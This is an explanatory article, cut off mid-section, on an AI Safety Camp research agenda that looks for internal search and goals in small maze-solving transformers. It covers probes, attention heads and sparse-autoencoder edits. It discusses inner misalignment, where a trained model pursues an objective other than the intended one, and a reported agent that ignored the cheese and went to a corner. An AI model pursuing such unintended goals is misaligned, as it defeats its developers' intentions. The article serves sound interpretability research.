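# The AI Safety Camp agenda on mesa-optimization in maze-solving transformers

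## What the 2023 agenda proposed and why it chose mazes

Mesa-optimization occurs when a machine-learning process, itself an optimizer, produces a model that runs its own optimization process. AI safety researchers worry that such a model could pursue an objective its developers never chose. In May 2023 a team from the eighth AI Safety Camp, a research programme on risks from AI, proposed to study the problem by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to solve mazes, and then looking inside the trained networks for search and for goals. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023), posted on the forum LessWrong, set out the training method, a list of hypotheses and the planned experiments. Michael Ivanitskiy led the team, which also included Guillaume Corlouer, Chris Mathwin, Lucia Quirke, Can Rager,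 Tilman Räuker, Rusheb Shah, Alex Spies and Dan Valentine. Their cohort ran from March to June 2023, according to Rager's project summary, *Maze Solving Transformer Models*, so the post came out about halfway through and left the results for later.

The agenda's vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper counts a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that meets this definition. The base objective is whatever the training process rewards, which for the maze networks is predicting the next token of a correct path. Inner misalignment occurs when the mesa-optimizer's own objective differs from the base objective. The paper gives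 the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training, so only a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would show which objective the agent learned.

On this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not on how well it behaves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; the person who designed it did the searching. A claim that a maze network is a mesa-optimizer therefore needs evidence of both a computation that considers possible routes and a represented goal that determines which route comes out. An internal map of the maze is neither of these, since a network could hold a perfect map of the passages and still pick every step by rule of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will have a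 coherent objective, but added that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for one.

### From chess to mazes

Ivanitskiy, a doctoral student in applied mathematics, had interned at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and tried there to find search inside a fairly large transformer trained on human chess games. In the proposal for the camp project, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, Ivanitskiy wrote that this had turned out more ambitious than expected, and that it was not clear what "finding search" would mean.

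Two of Ivanitskiy's colleagues, NicholasKees and janus, had written about that confusion at length in *Searching for Search* (2022). They pointed out that people often search quite differently from textbook algorithms, which generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the scores to refine the next round. A chess master sees groups of pieces as single units, and a traveller planning a long trip starts from a constraint, such as needing a flight, rather than from a list of complete itineraries. A network that had learned to search this way might never form anything an observer would recognize as a candidate solution. They also gave reasons to expect no search at all. Information in a transformer passes only upward through a fixed number of layers, which limits the number of sequential steps before each prediction. And because layers do not share weights, training has to learn a subroutine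 separately for every layer that uses it. They recommended training transformers on "searchy" data, such as mazes or chess games, and looking for search there.

An early draft of that post, *Searching for Search (old)*, explains what makes a task call for search. On a smooth hill with a single summit, stepping upward always works, so looking ahead gains nothing. At the other extreme is breaking a cryptographic hash, where a failed guess gives no information about the next one. Mazes lie in between because they have plenty of structure, but it is hard to tell early on whether a passage leads anywhere. They are also practical, since computer scientists know the algorithms that solve them, a program can generate and label as many examples as anyone wants, and a small network can learn the task on a small budget. The proposal for the team's 2024 follow-up, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations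 in Transformers*, adds that a maze can have an explicit or an implied goal, and that scoring a maze solver is much easier than scoring a chess player.

*Searching for Searching for Search*, a reply written mostly in 2022, describes looking for search inside networks as "conceptually fraught to the point that it may not be worth pursuing". Using mazes partly answers this objection, because researchers can list the known maze algorithms and check a network for each. A negative result would still not rule out an algorithm that nobody had thought to list.

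### How a transformer reads a maze

The planned method was mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, here one per cell of the maze plus a few punctuation marks. Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, which initially encodes the token and its place in the sequence. The network has a stack of layers, and every component in them reads the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back in (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, while the other main component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network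 converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

The maze network receives each maze as a sequence of tokens rather than a picture. The sequence lists the connections (open passages between neighbouring cells) in scrambled order, then the start cell and the target cell. The network has to continue it with the path, one cell at a time. A wall is a connection missing from the list. The token "(2,1)" doesn't show that the cell is next to "(3,1)", so the network has to learn the geometry of the grid from examples. tilmanr and colleagues counted n⁴ pairwise relations between cell tokens in an n×n maze, or 1,296 for a 6×6 grid. Only the training examples discourage the network from jumping through walls. The team compared this with language models, which also learn grammar, and whatever human values they learn, from examples.

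The team trained on mazes made by randomized depth-first search (RDFS). A program repeatedly opens a passage to a random unvisited neighboring cell and moves there, backing up when no unvisited neighbors remain. The resulting maze has no loops, so exactly one path joins any two cells.

### One maze, worked through

The post prints one example in full, a 6×6 maze with 35 connections. In the drawing below, coordinates give the row from the top and then the column from the left, both starting at zero. S marks the start at (0,0), T marks the target at (3,2), and asterisks mark the correct path of 23 moves.

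```
S---*---o---o---o---o
|   |   |
o   *   o   *---*---*
    |       |       |
*---*   *---*   *---*
|   |   |       |
*   o   T---o   *   o
|   |       |   |   |
*   o---o   o   *---*
|                   |
*---*---*---*---*---*
```

Three moves bring the path to (2,1), two grid steps from the target, ignoring walls. From there one passage leads down to (3,1), one step from the target, and another leads left to (2,0), three steps away. Following the rule "move closer to the target" would lead to (3,1), but that passage continues through (4,1) to a dead end at (4,2), separated from the target by a single wall. The correct move is to (2,0), the first of 20 moves on a detour around the edge of the maze to the target.

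"Move closer" is a heuristic, a learned shortcut that often gives the right step without considering future steps. Internal search is computation that considers future steps before the network chooses a move. tilmanr and colleagues distinguished the two in roughly this way, but acknowledged that some of their hypotheses fall on a continuum between them and that sophisticated search may be hard to tell from crude heuristics that happen to work well enough.

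Ivanitskiy's proposal contains an argument that would make the job easier. According to *Understanding Search in Transformers*, if two first steps both look plausible and the network reliably takes the right one, it must in some sense have solved the entire maze by the time it produces that first token. The example maze shows how much this argument depends on "plausible" and "reliably". The wrong first step, (1,0), is a dead end that occurs in only one connection in the list, so a network could reject it by counting mentions. The next fork is harder, because the wrong cell, (0,2), occurs in three connections and opens onto a branch of five cells. At (2,1), counting doesn't help, because the right and wrong cells each occur twice.

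If a network reliably chose the right first step over thousands of mazes, that would show that its first prediction depended on information about distant passages. It would not show that the network had already solved the maze. In a maze without loops, the right first step depends only on which branch contains the target, and the network could identify that branch without working out the order of the moves inside it.

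The absence of loops also means that only one path leads to the target, so a network can solve every maze without comparing routes. A researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety organization, noticed the same thing in a recurrent network, which repeats a single computation on an image of the maze. According to *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, this network appeared to rule out cells with only one way in, then the cells that had become dead ends as a result, and so on until only the path remained. On the example maze, with start and target exempt, the first round of this procedure removes six cells, and after four rounds all twelve cells off the path are gone. The path is 23 moves long, but the procedure takes only four rounds, which a transformer with few layers might manage.

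The FAR AI researcher called the recurrent network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but thought its range of goals was too narrow to be of much use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. It is doubtful that the network's procedure counts as search under the 2019 definition. The procedure narrows a space of possibilities and takes the target as an input, but it never proposes or scores a route.

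### The hypotheses and the planned tests

The team's guesses about what a trained network might contain range from single attention heads to whole algorithms.

| Hypothesis | What the network would do | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice-adjacency heads | An attention head at the token for one cell attends to the cells one grid step away, whether or not a wall intervenes | Attention that concentrates on grid neighbours across many mazes |
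| Adjacency circuit | At least two attention layers together find each mention of a cell in the connection list and pick up the cell joined to it | Attention that follows open passages only; swapping these activations between mazes changes which next cells get high probability |
| Bottlenecks | Cells that every solution must cross receive extra weight | More attention to such cells than to others equally far away |
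| Explicit targets | Some layer represents the target cell | Overwriting that representation with another cell's sends the path to the other cell |
| Discarding dead ends | Early layers rule out cells with only one neighbour left | Reading the middle layers as if they were the last (the "logit lens") shows dead ends losing probability layer by layer |
| Parallel paths | The network extends several routes at once and picks one near the end | Before the choice, activations hold cells from rejected routes as well as from the chosen one |
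| Representation of the future path | At a fork, the residual stream holds cells that the path will visit later | A linear classifier, or probe, can tell from the activations whether the path will cross a given cell |

The post itself pairs the dead-end hypothesis with the logit lens, the future-path hypothesis with probes, and the target hypothesis with an edit that would redirect the network. The other entries in the last column follow from the hypotheses. Adjacency heads and circuits would amount to a map, and an explicit target would amount to a goal. Parallel paths would count as search under any definition. The bottleneck idea is hard to test on RDFS mazes because they have no loops. Every solution must cross every cell on the path, so extra weight on bottlenecks would look the same as extra weight on the answer.

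Probes for the future path can also mislead, because a probe can pick up a feature that merely correlates with the intended one. NicholasKees and janus gave the example of a probe for "king safety" in a chess network that might actually detect the number of pieces on the board. The same problem arises in mazes. Once the path in the example has entered (2,0), the next nine moves are forced, so a network with only a map of that corridor would already represent nine future cells. A note in *Searching for Search (old)* signed "michael", presumably Ivanitskiy, sets a stricter standard. If a network considers a future state, there should be a causal chain from the activations that represent that state to the activations that produce the move.

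Forced moves also complicate the scoring. Of the 23 moves in the example, 19 are forced for a solver that respects walls and never turns back. A network that had learned only to follow corridors would get all 19 right. The team therefore planned to score decisions at forks separately. They also planned to measure how hard a set of mazes is with a "baseline solver" that follows the same two rules and guesses at forks. It would solve this maze, which has four two-way forks, one time in sixteen.

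Further tests would use mazes of other sizes, mazes with loops, and open fields without walls. The reasoning was that a network that searches should handle these changes better than one that relies on memorized patterns. This is plausible as a general tendency, but dead-end filling is a counterexample. It works on loop-free mazes of any size but fails on mazes with loops, because the cells on a loop always keep two neighbours. Failure on mazes with loops would therefore not prove that a network had learned only superficial shortcuts.

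tilmanr and colleagues foresaw three outcomes. The network might memorize the training mazes and do badly on new ones, which they considered the least interesting result and hoped to avoid by adjusting the training settings. It might learn heuristics without search, and even so it could contain a model of the maze worth studying. Or it might learn to search, in which case they expected the search to run over heuristics and not cell by cell. They made no strong prediction, and thought it "fairly plausible" that no systematic search would appear at all.

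### Looking for the wrong goal

In the mazes described so far, the input includes the target cell, so the network has little opportunity to acquire a goal of its own. The camp proposal included a more direct test of inner misalignment. A program labels every cell with a point in n-dimensional space, drawn from a distribution P. The experimenters choose a set of labels T. Each training example shows the labels, the connections, a starting cell and the shortest path to the nearest cell whose label is in T, but does not specify T. Once the network reliably heads for cells with labels in T, the experimenters switch to a different label distribution, P′, and infer from the network's paths which set T′ it now seeks.

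Suppose the labels are numbers between 0 and 1, and the target set T runs from 0.9 to 1.1. In training, the rules "between 0.9 and 1.1" and "at least 0.9" match the same cells. Testing with labels between 0 and 2 would distinguish them, because a network that walks to a cell labelled 1.5 has learned the second rule. *Understanding Search in Transformers* also proposes variants that put example paths to a different target set in the prompt, to see whether the network's own target changes, or that add a set of cells the path must avoid.

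On its own, the design measures only what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective, the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve. A network that used only heuristics, with no search, would also have a T′. Demonstrating inner misalignment in the strict sense would also require finding the search inside the network and showing that T′ directs it.

The same gap between behaviour and mechanism came up in the comments under the LessWrong post. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher whose work on redirecting maze agents had inspired the explicit-target hypothesis, objected to a passage about a system that identifies "alternative objectives" as it explores future states. He asked whether the system was the network or the process that trained it, whether the network represented these objectives internally, and who desired the "desired outcome" mentioned in the passage. Rager conceded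 that the wording was unclear, and the team rewrote the paragraph. Rager explained that they had meant that a transformer may learn an objective which achieves the same training loss as the intended one but does not generalize. For example, if the end of the path was always in the top right corner during training, the network might learn to go to that corner.

Rager's answer settles what "system" referred to, but not whether the network would represent the corner as a goal or merely have a habit of moving up and to the right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports such a failure in an agent trained by reward to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the corner. Scattering the cheese over a larger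 region during training helped, but the agent kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. In the camp team's training data, the start and the target fall on random cells, so a network that always headed for one corner would have done badly from the beginning. To produce this failure, the team would have had to skew the targets' positions on purpose, as Langosco and colleagues did with the cheese.

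## What the first maze models did, and what could be read from them

The team's first results came out in December 2023. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies et al., 2023) describes two small transformers that the team trained on mazes and then examined without altering them. A workshop version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, appeared in published proceedings in 2024.

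### The mazes and the two networks

*A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) had already described maze-dataset, the library that made the mazes. The library finds the shortest path from start to target in each maze with A*, a standard search algorithm. It numbers the cells so that a small maze uses the same tokens as the top-left corner of a larger one, which lets experimenters run a network on smaller mazes than those it was trained on. The version described in the journal paper *maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, October 2025) can write a maze as text in more than 5.8 million formats. Other groups have used the library to study diffusion models and the spatial reasoning of language models.

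Besides the agenda's loop-free RDFS mazes, the experiments used "forkless" mazes, in which no cell has more than two open sides. Such a maze is a single corridor, so the only decision is which way to set off. The team also made mazes with loops by opening each remaining wall between neighbouring cells in an RDFS maze with probability 0.1. A 6×6 grid has 60 pairs of neighbouring cells and an RDFS maze connects 35 of them, so this adds two or three connections on average.

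The smaller network, hallway, has 6 layers, 4 attention heads per layer and about 1.2 million parameters, and was trained only on mazes without forks. The larger one, jirpy, has 12 layers, 16 heads per layer and about 9.6 million parameters, and was trained on sparsely connected mazes of various sizes with several forks. The table of settings in the paper's appendix swaps the two parameter counts. The counts given here match the main text and the team's poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. They also fit a rough estimate for this design of 12 × layers × width² parameters, which gives 1.2 million for hallway's width of 128 and 9.4 million for jirpy's 256. Hallway was trained to predict the whole sequence, including the randomly ordered connections, while only errors on the path tokens counted in jirpy's training.

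### Reaching the target through walls

The team tested each network on 256 new mazes of every type. The network wrote whole paths, which the team calls rollouts, by repeatedly choosing the most probable next token. A rollout is exactly correct if it matches the shortest path. It is valid if it keeps to the open passages, even if it doubles back. It reaches the target if its last cell is the target. In a separate test, the team supplied the start cell and checked only the first step.

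| Network | Mazes | Exactly correct | Valid | Target reached | First step correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jirpy | 6×6 RDFS | 82.4% | 84.0% | 99.2% | 86.7% |
| jirpy | 7×7 RDFS | 29.3% | 29.7% | 98.4% | 60.2% |
| jirpy | 6×6 RDFS with extra connections | 70.7% | 87.1% | 100.0% | 84.4% |
| jirpy | 6×6 forkless | 38.7% | 53.5% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| hallway | 6×6 forkless | 38.3% | 54.3% | 87.1% | 71.5% |
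| hallway | 6×6 RDFS | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.5% | 67.2% |
| hallway | 7×7 RDFS with extra connections | 17.6% | 74.2% | 28.9% | 66.8% |

With 256 mazes per row, the sampling error is at most about six percentage points either way.

On 6×6 RDFS mazes, jirpy missed the target only twice, but 16% of its rollouts left the open passages, typically by going through a wall. Almost all of its valid paths were exactly correct. After a wrong turn in a loop-free maze, jirpy could reach the target only by doubling back or crossing a wall. The training examples contain neither, and jirpy nearly always crossed the wall.

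Many of these failures probably began with the first step. jirpy got that step right in 86.7% of mazes, so if the mazes in the two tests were alike, about three quarters of its faulty paths went wrong immediately. In the agenda's example maze, a solver that knew every passage but guessed among them would choose the correct first step about 56% of the time, averaged over all 36 possible starting cells. jirpy did far better than that on 6×6 mazes, so its first prediction must have used information about which branch held the target. But jirpy was still less reliable than Ivanitskiy's original argument required.

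tilmanr and colleagues wanted to know what changes would make a network ignore constraints that it seemed to follow in training. Adding one row and one column to the maze was enough. On 7×7 mazes, the model's first step was hardly better than a guess, and fewer than a third of its paths were correct.

This may be due to the input format as much as to the maze. A 7×7 RDFS maze has 48 connections, compared with 35 in a 6×6 maze, so its prompt is 52 tokens longer. jirpy also did badly on forkless 6×6 mazes, which have shorter prompts than full mazes, even though a single corridor should be easier for any procedure that works from the passages. The team reported on its poster that later networks with relative position encodings, which mark the distance between tokens instead of each token's place in the sequence, did much better on both longer and shorter mazes. The agenda had treated poor generalization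 as a sign that a network relied on heuristics and did not search. That inference is weak for jirpy, because a sound procedure could also fail when tokens are in unfamiliar positions.

Loops hurt performance less. With a few extra connections in the maze, jirpy stayed within the passages slightly more often than before. Its 70.7% for exact paths is a lower bound, since such mazes can have two equally short solutions. A network that relied purely on filling dead ends should have trouble with loops. But each maze had only two or three added connections, and many of the loops may lie away from the path, so the result is only weak evidence against jirpy relying purely on that procedure.

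The 7×7 figures, 98.4% for reaching the target and 29.3% for correct paths, could come from a network that copies the target cell at the end of its path. Every prompt contains that cell between two marker tokens, and every training path ends with it and an end-of-path marker. A network that had learned to finish by copying the marked cell would pass the test for reaching the target whatever path it wrote before, without planning towards the target. The figures therefore don't establish that the network kept a goal when it failed to follow the rules for pursuing it.

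hallway also shows that the pattern can run the other way. On 7×7 mazes with extra connections, 74.2% of its rollouts kept to the passages but only 28.9% reached the target. When the team supplied a correct path that had already arrived at the target, hallway ended it properly 99.6% of the time. Knowing when to stop and knowing how to get there were evidently different skills. The agenda's proposed edit to the target's representation would be a stronger test for a goal, and the poster lists such retargeting among the next steps.

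### What the attention heads attend to

The team began studying the networks' internals by looking at the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer processes them. In both networks, the distance between two cells' embeddings was correlated with the cells' distance on the grid, at least for cells close together. Neighbouring cells often appear on either side of a connector in the training data, which is presumably how the networks learned which cells are close. A cell's embedding is the same in every maze, so it can reflect the layout of the grid but not the walls of a particular maze. tilmanr and colleagues had expected the embeddings to encode proximity, and linked this to the networks' jumps over walls.

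To find attention heads that might influence the next step, Ivanitskiy and colleagues used direct logit attribution. The method measures how far the vector that one head adds to the residual stream points towards the correct token:

```
C(l,h) = average over all (p,c) of  LayerNorm( R(l,h)(p) ) · ( E(c) − r(c) )

r(c)   = average of E(t) over all tokens t except c
```

Here p is a prompt, c is the correct next token, R(l,h)(p) is what head h in layer l writes for that prompt, and E(c) is the embedding of the correct token. LayerNorm rescales the head's output as the network would. Subtracting r(c) means a head gets no credit for raising all tokens equally and scores well only if it favours the correct token over the others.

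A head's high score does not prove that the network relies on it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a case in a four-layer transformer where later components erase what earlier ones wrote, which makes the scores misleading. Ivanitskiy and colleagues used the scores only to choose heads for closer study and left ablation (disabling a head to see what breaks) for future work.

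The closer study of hallway examined head 3 in layer 5, the last layer counting from zero. In a sample of 200 cases, this head attended overwhelmingly to cells one step away along an open passage. The team called it an adjacency head. It differs from the agenda's lattice-adjacency head, which would ignore walls. In the agenda's example maze, the cells (2,1) and (2,2) are side by side, but a wall separates them and the open route between them is 19 steps long. When the path reaches (2,1), a lattice-adjacency head would attend to (2,2) as much as to the open neighbours. The head in hallway gives neighbours behind walls only a little attention.

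This is closer to the agenda's "adjacency circuit", which was supposed to need at least two attention layers. The five layers before a last-layer head could do the preparation, although the team did not trace how. Erasure is also less of a concern because only the last MLP comes after the head. But the 2024 version reports "preliminary evidence" and says that adjacency heads may play a role in computing valid paths. Following a corridor is also almost all that hallway had to learn, and a head that picks out the open neighbours would be useful for that even if the network did no search.

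Two other heads in hallway seem to deal with the target. Head 0 in layer 5 attends to earlier mentions of the current cell, mainly the one between the target markers, which would let the network detect that it has reached the target. Head 2 in layer 1 consistently attends to the marker just after the target cell. The researchers guess that a later head then finds the target by attending to the token before that marker. This would be a reversed form of the "induction head", a known mechanism for continuing a sequence that has occurred before. If so, the network could use the target both to choose a direction and to determine when to stop. That would fit the agenda's hypothesis of an explicit target, but the evidence so far consists of attention patterns.

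### Reading the maze from a single token

The best evidence for an internal map comes from jirpy. The team looked at the token that opens the path. It is the last one in the prompt, so its residual stream can hold information about every connection in the list. For every layer, every cell and each of the cell's four sides, they trained a linear probe to detect a wall. They took the approach from Nanda (2023), *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation*, a study of a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The rule for each probe is:

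```
predict a wall at (x, y, dir)  if  R_l(t) · p_l(x, y, dir) > 0.5
```

R_l(t) is the residual stream at layer l for the chosen token t, and p_l(x, y, dir) is the direction the probe learned for one side of one cell. A 6×6 maze has 144 such sides, or wall slots, and the probes read all of them from one vector of 256 numbers. The probes were most accurate at layer 2 of jirpy's twelve layers, and their accuracy fell in later layers. In the team's wider survey of trained networks, five solved mazes well and had maps that the probes could read with more than 90% accuracy. The map was clearest at layer 2 in four of these networks and at layer 3 in the fifth. jirpy had the highest probe accuracy of all.

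In a full 6×6 maze without loops, a probe can get about 65% of the slots right without any information about the particular maze. The 24 slots on the outer edge always hold a wall. The other 120 belong to the 60 pairs of neighbouring cells, each counted from both sides. Because 35 of those pairs are connected, 70 slots are open and 50 hold a wall. A probe that always answers "wall" on the edge and "open" everywhere else is therefore right for 94 of the 144 slots. (The figure would be different for sparser mazes.) An accuracy above 90% is far better than this, so the vector contains a great deal of information about the particular maze. At exactly 90%, though, about 14 slots would still be wrong, which is some way short of the "faithful" reconstruction of the entire maze that the paper's abstract describes.

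Nanda warned that a probe may compute the property it is supposed to read, or pick up a by-product that the network never uses. The first problem is less of a concern with linear probes, which are too simple to compute much themselves, but they can still pick up unused by-products. In the Othello study, Nanda edited the residual stream along the probe directions, and the network then chose moves that were legal on the edited board. The 2023 maze paper contains no such test. The drop in accuracy after layer 2 is ambiguous for the same reason. Later layers might be turning the map into a decision about the next step, or they might be overwriting information that the network doesn't use.

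The probes found no clear map in hallway, so the adjacency head and the map come from different networks, and nobody had shown that any head used the map. On the poster, the team concluded that training a network to follow paths rather than solve mazes does not lead to a world model, their term for an internal representation that mirrors the structure of the task. The comparison with jirpy can't establish this, because jirpy is also larger and deeper and had a different training signal.

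A failed probe is also only weak evidence that a network has no map, because the experimenters decide in advance what form the map should take. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on worked Sudoku solutions. They report in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* that it organized information about the board by rows, columns and boxes, rather than cell by cell as a person might expect. A maze network could likewise store corridors or branches, which probes for single walls might miss.

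The last method, the tuned lens, shows how the prediction develops from layer to layer. The agenda had planned to use the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the logit lens unreliable; in one language model, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. They instead trained a linear translator for each layer to turn its residual stream into an estimate of the final layer's, and read the next-token probabilities from that estimate.

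Ivanitskiy and colleagues applied this to the path cells in 50 of jirpy's rollouts. They compared the total probability on all grid neighbours of the current cell with the probability on those connected to it by an open passage. After the first layer, the residual stream already contained much of the information that narrows down the next token. From layer 2 onwards, open neighbours gained probability relative to walled-off ones, and the distinction sharpened gradually in later layers. The timing fits a network that builds a map early and then uses it to rule out illegal steps, but it does not show how jirpy chooses between two legal steps at a fork, where search would matter. The paper does not report the agenda's test of whether dead ends lose probability, or its probes for cells further along the path.

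### Maps and performance during training

The team also ran the probes on copies of the networks saved at different points in training. In jirpy, the map became more readable when the network's performance was improving most sharply. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compare this to "grokking", in which a network's accuracy on new examples jumps, sometimes long after it has mastered the training examples. They call the overlap in timing suggestive but incomplete evidence that the map contributes to jirpy's behaviour.

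Both improvements could also have a common cause. If jirpy learned at some point to gather the connection list at the token that opens the path, both the probes and the later layers would have more information available there, even if those layers used it in a form unrelated to the probe directions.

Some of the other trained networks in the survey solved mazes well even though the probes could not recover a map from them, so a linearly readable map is not necessary for good performance. The probes did recover one from the very best networks. Apart from the map, only the width of the residual stream and the length of training seemed to correlate with better performance, and those correlations were too weak for firm conclusions. A wide network trained for a long time might become good at mazes and, independently, come to hold information that is easy to decode.

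Every result in the paper is correlational, because the team observed the networks without changing anything inside them. If a network's internal map guides its path, removing a wall from the map should make the network's path go through the gap. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports difficulty editing the map along the probe directions and uses a different method instead.

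## What happened when the model's map of the maze was edited

Spies and colleagues set out to edit single passages in a network's internal map of a maze. They posted their study in December 2024, revised it in March 2025 and presented it as a poster at a workshop on world models at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

### Two networks, two ways of marking position

The team trained a range of transformers on loop-free mazes and kept the best network for each of two ways of encoding a token's position. These two networks, Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes, respectively. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters, twice as many as jirpy. The training set combined complete 5×5 mazes with sparser 6×6 ones, all placed inside a 7×7 grid. It therefore included every cell token of a 7×7 maze but no full maze of that size.

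Attention has no built-in sense of order, so a transformer needs something to mark where each token stands. Stan has a learned table of 512 vectors, one per position, and adds the matching vector to each token's embedding. Terry uses rotary encodings, which add nothing to the embedding. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query vector q at the current token with a key vector k at each earlier one. Rotary encodings turn both vectors by an angle proportional to their positions before the comparison:

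```
score(m, n) = (R(m) q) · (R(n) k) = q · R(n − m) k
```

R(m) is the rotation for position m. The result depends only on the difference between positions m and n, so "one token back" means the same thing at position 20 as at position 200. Stan has to learn each entry of its table separately, and it gets no training on positions that the training mazes never reach. The table's 262,144 parameters account for the whole difference in size between the two networks. When the team tested all its networks on mazes with more connections than any in training, only those with rotary encodings had any success.

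### From a list of passages to a map

Each connection in the input takes up four tokens: a cell, a connector, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The semicolon is the same token every time and initially carries no information about the maze. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to the two cells, which are one and three tokens back. These heads write transformed copies of the cells' embeddings into the semicolon's residual stream, which then holds the connection.

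Stan's three heads divide the cells like the squares of a chessboard. Head 3 attends mostly to cells of even parity (row and column numbers that add up to an even number) and head 7 to odd ones, while head 5 often splits its attention and sometimes takes the place of head 7. Neighbouring cells always have opposite parity, so the heads can collect both ends of a connection whichever comes first in the list. Terry's heads seem to do something similar, but each in its own patches of the grid, and the pattern is much less clear.

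On a 6×6 maze with 35 connections, Stan's heads attended to the wrong cells after about position 100. They looked five and seven places back, to the cells of the previous connection. The 24 connections of a complete 5×5 maze fill 96 positions, so the error began close to where those training mazes end. Stan had probably learned the later entries of its position table poorly.

The first layer builds a modest map. The input already lists every connection, and each semicolon now holds one of them in a more usable form. The 2023 probes of jirpy had read the whole maze's walls from a single token, which requires the network to combine the connections. The importance of the new finding depends on whether later layers use the connections held at the semicolons. To test that, the team had to find out exactly how the network writes them.

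### Finding one connection among the activations

Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, by letting the features' directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them again. It is a small second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. In the standard form:

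```
f    = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x'   = W_dec f + b_dec
loss = |x − x'|²  +  λ · (sum of the strengths in f)
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, so training favours a few features that each contribute a lot to the reconstruction. Spies and colleagues trained one SAE per network on the residual stream after the first layer. Each SAE had 2,048 features, four times the number of dimensions in the stream, and a sparsity weight λ of 0.01.

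To check that the SAEs had missed nothing important, the team ran each network on the rebuilt vectors in place of the originals. The average prediction error stayed the same to two decimals, at 6.35 for Stan and 8.18 for Terry. Replacing the vectors with zeros raised Stan's error to 8.61 but Terry's only slightly, to 8.52, so the check is less informative for Terry.

An SAE receives no labels, so someone has to work out which feature represents which connection. The team first compared the features in mazes with and without a given connection. This worked only sometimes, because adding a connection can also change the solution, and therefore the features related to the path. Decision trees worked better. A decision tree classifies examples through a series of yes-or-no tests, here whether a particular feature is above some threshold. For each connection, the team trained a tree on 10,000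 examples, half of them with the connection, to predict from the features at a semicolon whether that connection came just before it. The features used in the tree's tests are the ones that carry this information.

In Terry, a single feature was nearly enough for the trees to identify each connection. Feature 250, for example, represents the passage between (1,2) and (1,3). In Stan, the trees used two features, one specific to the connection and a general "semicolon" feature, number 1422, that appeared for every connection in the maze. A second SAE trained on Stan produced the same two-part code, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Spies and colleagues speculate that the code arises because Stan adds position vectors to the stream that also carries the map, and separates the two imperfectly.

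They also think the two-part code explains why earlier edits along probe directions failed. If g is the general feature's direction and s is the specific feature's direction, Stan's semicolon after a given connection contains roughly g + s. A linear probe trained to detect that connection finds a single direction, which may well mix the two. Pushing the stream along that direction then also changes g, which is part of the code for every other connection.

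This account is plausible, but the location of the edits may matter as much as their direction. The 2023 probes read the map from the token that opens the path. If later layers look up connections at the semicolons, an edit to the path token could fail even with a perfect direction. A good linear probe might also have done as well as an SAE in Terry, where one direction per connection is nearly enough.

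### Comparing the features with the heads

The attention heads and the SAE features came from separate lines of work, so the team could check one against the other. For Stan, they calculated what the three heads should write for each connection:

```
v(connection) = sum over heads h and cells c of  a(h,c) · W_OV(h) · t(c)
```

Here t(c) is the embedding of one of the two cells, W_OV(h) is the fixed matrix that head h applies to whatever it copies, and a(h,c) is the head's attention to that cell, averaged over 100 examples. These vectors closely matched the SAE's directions for the same connections, but only after the team combined each specific feature with −0.6 times the general one, a value they chose to make the match as close as possible. This tuning only slightly weakens the evidence, because one number shared by every connection is very unlikely to make dozens of long vectors each line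 up with the right partner.

A second comparison did not use the fitted number. At the semicolon after a connection, the team replaced one head's output with its average from 500 examples without that connection, and measured how the SAE features changed. In Stan, the features for a connection changed when the team replaced the output of the heads thought to build them, with the same chessboard division of the grid. In Terry, the replacements also had noticeable effects, but without a clear pattern. The account of how a network builds its map is therefore better supported for Stan, although the experiments on how a network uses the map worked better in Terry.

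### Opening and closing passages

To add a connection, Spies and colleagues set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had seen for it in a small sample. They had to use other connections' semicolons because a connection missing from the list has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. They ran 200 examples for each connection and counted only mazes the network had solved before the edit. An edit succeeded if the network then behaved correctly for the altered maze.

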